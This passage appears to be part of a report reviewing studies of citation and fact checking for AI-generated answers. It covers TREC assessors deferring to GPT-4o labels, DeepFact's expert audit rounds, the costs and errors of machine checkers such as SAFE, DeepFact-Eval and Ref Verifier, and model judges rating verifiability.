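| Partial | None | 42% | 27% | 27% |
| None | None | 76% | 85% | 84% |

Copying predicts most of the results to within about two percentage points. The main exception is the third row. When GPT-4o's label was "full support", assessors who knew the label still answered "no support" as often as those who didn't. They evidently kept overruling the model when the two verdicts were furthest apart.

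The good fit doesn't prove that anyone copied GPT-4o's verdicts, because an assessor who reread the passage and found GPT-4o right would produce the same numbers. The remaining disagreements can help distinguish the two explanations. If assessors had reread carefully, they would have accepted GPT-4o's verdict mainly where it was right, so it would have been wrong in most of the remaining disagreements.

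Thakur and colleagues had another person judge 537 of the disagreements from scratch.

| Condition | Sided with GPT-4o | Sided with the assessor | Chose the third label |
|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 51% | 31% | 18% |
| With GPT-4o's label shown | 52% | 37% | 11% |

Assessors seem to have given way to GPT-4o about equally often whether it was right or wrong, which looks more like deference than help. The independent judge sided with GPT-4o in 52% of the remaining disagreements, about the same share as before. If assessors had given way only where GPT-4o was right, 63 of every 100 original disagreements would have remained, and GPT-4o would have been right in 14 of those, or 22%.

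This evidence is indirect. The two conditions used different queries, and the calculation depends on one person's judgment. If some of that person's verdicts were guesses, any difference between the conditions would look smaller than it is. Nobody re-judged the items on which the assessor and GPT-4o agreed, so any wrong labels that assessors accepted went unnoticed. A better experiment would use the same items in both conditions and show GPT-4o's label to a random half of the assessors.

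Deference may even have made the labels slightly more accurate. About 16 of every 100 judgments changed from disagreeing with the model to agreeing with it. If the independent judge was right, and those 16 were typical of the original disagreements, about eight went from wrong to right, five went from right to wrong, and three stayed wrong. The gain depends on the model being right more often than the assessor when they disagree, and an employer who is confident of that has little reason to pay for the assessor.

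The assessors and the model made different kinds of mistakes. One answer said that Taylor Swift's romance with Joe Jonas was age-appropriate because both were 19. The passage gives both ages and calls the romance "perfectly age-appropriate", but the assessor marked the sentence unsupported. Thakur and colleagues found that assessors sometimes missed statements in the middle or at the end of a passage, even though the passages were short. Assessors also occasionally marked a sentence as supported when the passage did not contain the claim, perhaps because they knew the subject.

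GPT-4o sometimes overlooked the end of a sentence, or labeled a sentence partially supported when it only shared a theme with the passage. It once failed to distinguish police from security specialists. Because people and the model make different mistakes, they could catch more by judging separately than either does alone, but this advantage shrinks if the person sees the model's label first. Using a second model is less promising, because when Llama 3.1 judged the same disagreements, it mostly agreed with GPT-4o (kappa 0.60 for the items judged from scratch).

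The study gives no rating times, so it doesn't show whether the draft labels saved any work.

### What TREC did next

TREC ran a similar experiment on relevance, or whether a passage helps to answer the query. According to NIST's *2024 RAG Search Track* (2025), some assessors worked without a model's help, some saw only passages that a model had already judged at least related, and some were also told the model's rating. *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (Upadhyay, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model's help did not appear to bring the results closer to fully manual ones, and that there was no obvious benefit to justify the cost of combining people and models.

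For 2025, TREC made the queries longer and allowed answers of up to 400 words. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) describes only two ways of judging support, either by NIST's assessors or by GPT-OSS 120B, an open OpenAI model. Assessors no longer correct a model's support labels, though they still edit model-written lists of the facts a good answer should contain. In *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026), which tests how well research tools revise their reports, a model does the whole check, comparing each claim with the text of its cited sources.

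Like AutoAIS, GPT-4o was better at ranking systems than at judging single answers. In 2024, scores based on GPT-4o's labels ranked the 45 sets of answers much as scores based on the assessors' labels did. Kendall's tau, which measures how similar two rankings are (1 means identical), was 0.88 to 0.89 for judgments made from scratch. It was only about 0.5 for individual answers, which are what the checking rule concerns.

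### DeepFact: how specialists did alone

Huang and colleagues, from Duke University, Amazon and Boston University, tested people on full research reports, whereas TREC's assessors judged single sentences against short passages. The specialists they recruited were PhD students in fields such as public health and control theory, each with at least one first-author paper in the area. Each specialist wrote six research questions, received reports from three AI research tools, and chose the three reports they felt most confident about checking. The main test used 15 reports, which at three per specialist implies only five specialists.

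The specialists judged about 40 claims per report, selected for their importance and risk of being wrong. The researchers already knew the correct answer for 143 of the 621 claims. They had planted an error in 120 of these and confirmed that the other 23 were supported. The specialists knew that there were hidden tests and that their full pay depended on passing them.

The planted errors resembled mistakes that research tools make. One report correctly said that "L2 grit", or persistence in learning a second language, was among the factors associated with better listening scores in a study of Duolingo users. The altered version called grit the primary factor and said that motivation and age had little influence. Another alteration swapped the findings of two real papers on antibiotic resistance.

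Working alone, specialists judged 60.8% of the 143 claims correctly. Rejecting every claim would have scored 84%, because most were false. The published accuracy implies that specialists caught between 53% and 73% of the planted errors, depending on how many of the supported claims they got right.

The specialists, however, used a broader test than the checking rule. They counted a claim as supported if at least one source anywhere supported it and no equally credible source contradicted it. A claim could therefore pass even if its own citation didn't support it, or fail even if the citation did. Huang and colleagues chose this test because many claims in research reports have no citation, and because a cited paper may be outdated or disputed. The broader test also takes much more work, since the specialists had to search a whole literature, while the rule requires reading only one named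 source. Their 60.8% therefore probably understates how well they would have done under the rule.

### Reconsidering verdicts that a model disputes

Huang and colleagues then used a procedure they call Audit-then-Score:

1. A model checks every claim and gives a verdict with its reasons and evidence.
2. If the model's verdict differs from the current one, the specialist compares the reasons for both.
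3. The specialist adopts the model's verdict only if its evidence or reasoning is stronger.
4. The revised verdicts become the new answer key, which the researchers use to score the model.

The specialists did this three times, with a stronger model each time. They didn't know how good each model was, and the researchers told them that both the model and their own earlier verdicts could be wrong.

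| Round | Whose verdicts the specialists reviewed | Accuracy on known answers | Claims needing work | Share of specialists' time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; they judged alone | 60.8% | 621 | 65.5% |
| 1 | SmolAgents with GPT-4.1 | 80.4% | 361 | 21.1% |
| 2 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 | 85.3% | 247 | 7.7% |
| 3 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 90.9% | 182 | 5.7% |

(SmolAgents is a general-purpose research agent, and DeepFact-Eval is the researchers' own checker.) On average, a claim in round 1 took a little over half as long as one in round 0. By rounds 2 and 3, a claim took about 30% as long as in round 0, partly because the specialists already knew the reports and the evidence.

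The researchers published enough detail about the first audit to test for deference more directly than at TREC.

| Specialist's first verdict | Model's verdict | Claims | Specialist right after the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 64 | 64 |
| Right | Wrong | 23 | 19 |
| Wrong | Right | 40 | 32 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 16 | 0 |

Working alone, the specialists got 87 claims right, and the model got 104. After the audit, the specialists had 115 right, 11 more than if they had copied the model. They switched to the model's verdict in 80% of the cases where it was right and they were wrong, but in only 17% of the cases where they were right and it was wrong. In this experiment, unlike at TREC, people could mostly tell when to accept the model's verdict.

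Several differences could explain this. The specialists saw the model's reasons and evidence, while TREC's assessors saw only a label. The specialists had also given their own verdict first, knew the subject, and had money at stake. Huang and colleagues did not vary these conditions separately, so it isn't clear which mattered.

No group reconsidered its verdicts without a model's help, so some of the improvement may have come from reconsidering alone. The specialists changed 36 of their 143 verdicts, but this is not an overturn rate because they had already searched for sources before giving their first verdicts.

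The last row of the table shows the procedure's main weakness. When the specialist and the model made the same mistake, there was no dispute to settle, so the mistake went uncorrected. That happened on 16 of the 80 claims (one in five) on which they agreed at first. The share would probably be lower in ordinary reports, because most of the 143 claims contained errors designed to be hard to spot. But an employer who reviews only disputes will still miss some errors, however careful the reviews are.

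Reviewing every dispute may not be necessary. Huang and colleagues recalculated the results as if specialists had reviewed only a random share of disputes in each round. With three quarters of disputes reviewed, accuracy after round 3 was 89.5%, only 1.4 points lower than with all of them reviewed. With one quarter reviewed, it was 76.2%.

### What machine checking costs and misses

Experts spent more than 400 hours on DeepFact's 944 claims, which include a separate set from computer science. That is about 25 minutes per claim, or roughly $13 at the outside specialists' average pay of about $30 an hour.

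Machine checking is far cheaper. An early example is SAFE, which Wei, Yang and colleagues introduced in 2024 in *Long-form factuality in large language models*. It uses a language model to split an answer into separate facts, send Google Search queries about each one, and judge from the short extracts in the results whether the fact is supported. Like DeepFact, it looks for support anywhere, not just in the cited source. SAFE was designed for general answers, and research reports are much harder to check. The table compares it with newer checkers on DeepFact's main test, all using GPT-4.1. The fourth column is estimated from the published precision and recall.

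| Checker | Accuracy | Supported claims it passed | Unsupported claims it passed | Cost per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 55.9% | 41% | About 20% | Negligible |
| GPT-Researcher | 69.1% | 99% | 70–80% | $0.18 |
| DeepFact-Eval, ten claims at a time | 76.3% | 89% | About 40% | $0.21 |
| DeepFact-Eval, one claim at a time | 83.4% | 88% | 20–25% | $1.16 |

A checker that passed every claim would score about 60%, so SAFE did worse on this measure than no checking at all. It rejected most of the sound claims because search extracts rarely contain the evidence for a technical statement. GPT-Researcher, a general research agent, made the opposite mistake and accepted sources that were merely on the same topic as the claim. Its accuracy was higher, but it passed most of the unsupported claims, so it would be of little use to an employer who wants to catch them.

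Checking ten claims together cut DeepFact-Eval's cost by about 80%. Accuracy fell by only seven points, but the checker let through nearly twice as many unsupported claims. Huang and colleagues call the loss of quality minor. DeepFact-Eval's scores may also be somewhat inflated, because specialists settled the answer key after reading the checker's arguments.

At these rates, checking a report with 200 claims would cost about $230 with DeepFact-Eval's more careful version and about $2,500 with specialists. The specialists' total covers all four rounds, and the first round accounts for two thirds of it.

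### Ref Verifier: checking only the cited source

A tool for peer reviewers comes closer to the checking rule. *Ref Verifier* (Mocan, Angermeir and Kreitz, 2026) describes software that finds each sentence with a citation in a manuscript, downloads the cited paper, picks out the relevant passages, and gives a verdict on whether they support the sentence. The reviewer can click a passage to see it in the cited paper, and makes the final decision.

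The software's median running time was 634 seconds per manuscript, and the manuscripts had a median of 39 references and about 60 claims. That is around 10 seconds per claim, compared with about 46 seconds for people who checked answers against a whole article in the experiment by Irons and colleagues. But the software's time doesn't include the reviewer's reading. In most runs, finding and downloading the papers took more than half the running time.

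The tool found the full text of only 57.6% of 992 references, with rates ranging from 86% in computer science to 35% in biomedicine. More than half of the missing papers had no free copy online. A person with a library subscription could read many of these, so the tool's speed is an advantage only for sources it can access.

When the tool had the paper, its verdicts were often too cautious. They matched a human annotator's 71% of the time across eight manuscripts, and in the most common disagreement the tool's verdict was partial support and the annotator's was full support. A public set of biomedical citations has no category for partial support, so the tool's accuracy there depended on how the researchers counted its "partially supported" verdicts. It was 72% when they counted them as "supported" and only 32% when they counted them as "not enough information". TREC's assessors also disagreed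 with GPT-4o most often over partial support, and the checking rule depends on distinguishing it from full support.

The tool is also weak at finding the right passage. On 100 citations from the same biomedical set, with the model at its medium effort setting, the tool's verdicts were 73% accurate when the researchers supplied the relevant passages and 64% accurate when it used the three passages it ranked highest.

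### Model judges that see only the answer

A model judge can't check a citation if it is given only the answer. In *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI*, Ahmed, Dusanic and colleagues (2026) asked three models to rate how verifiable medical answers were on a scale from 1 to 5. The answers concerned 36 cases involving rare neuromuscular diseases. Some came from GPT-4.1 alone, some from GPT-4.1 with medical texts, and some from the researchers' own system, which attaches identifiers from PubMed, a database of medical papers.

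| Source of the answers | Rating from the answer alone | Rating with a citation report |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 alone | 4.34 | 1.38 |
| GPT-4.1 with medical texts | 4.58 | 1.43 |
| The researchers' system | 4.59 | 4.65 |

The first two kinds of answer contained no citations that a reader could verify, yet the judges rated them almost as highly as the third. The researchers then gave the judges a report that listed which PubMed identifiers existed, the titles of those papers, and whether they were relevant to the disease. Ratings for the first two kinds fell sharply, and agreement among the judges, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, rose from −0.09 to 0.89.

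Three neurologists rated the verifiability of a selection of the answers without relying on the report. Their average scores were 2.4, 3.0 and 2.5 for GPT-4.1's unaided answers, and 4.0, 3.7 and 3.8 for those from the researchers' system.

The experiment shows that these judges responded to how well-founded an answer sounded. It didn't test how well they would compare a claim with its source, because the report gave them the papers' titles and relevance ratings but not the text. The judges were also small or older models (GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3 Haiku), and newer ones may notice missing citations more reliably.

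Ahmed and colleagues tested their own system's citations by having GPT-4.1 compare 200 of its claims with the abstracts of the papers it cited. They highlight that 99% of the claims were not contradicted, but the abstracts directly supported only 53%. Most of the rest matched the topic of the abstract but were not stated in it. Those claims would fail under the checking rule unless a rater found support for them in the full paper.

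### Which parts still need a person

Software can confirm that a source exists, download it if it is freely available, and suggest passages. It can also guarantee that the passages appear in the source, as GopherCite's software did. In *VeriTrail* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025), a model selects numbered sentences from the source and the software discards any number that doesn't match a sentence, so the model can't invent a quotation.

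A person still needs to check the claims for which the model finds no support. The support may not exist, or it may be behind a paywall or in a section that the model overlooked. SAFE's many wrong rejections suggest that "no evidence found" is a poor reason to fail a claim. These claims take people the longest to check, so a model that handles only the easy ones will save a smaller share of the checking time than the share of claims it handles.

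People also have to decide whether a source supports a claim fully or only partly. A model can flag the part of a claim that seems to be missing from the source, and a rater can then look for that part. Raters should probably see the passage before any verdict. In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, people given the relevant paragraphs caught about twice as many wrong answers as people given only a model's explanation.

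Asking raters for their own verdict first would let the employer measure deference by counting how often they switched to the model's verdict and checking whether they were right to. It would also lose most of the time saved by starting from the model's verdict, since the specialists' unaided first round took two thirds of their time in DeepFact. A faster option is to hide the model's verdict on a random tenth of claims and compare the results with the rest.

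Models may soon be able to settle disputes without a person. When Huang and colleagues had models audit each other's verdicts, the audited verdicts were more accurate than the originals in every pairing. They plan to leave most future updates of their answer key to models and bring specialists back once the changes exceed 5% of the verdicts. They will still measure accuracy on the claims with known answers, which people had to confirm by hand. Without such claims, a developer can't tell whether two models agree because they are right or because they make the same mistakes.
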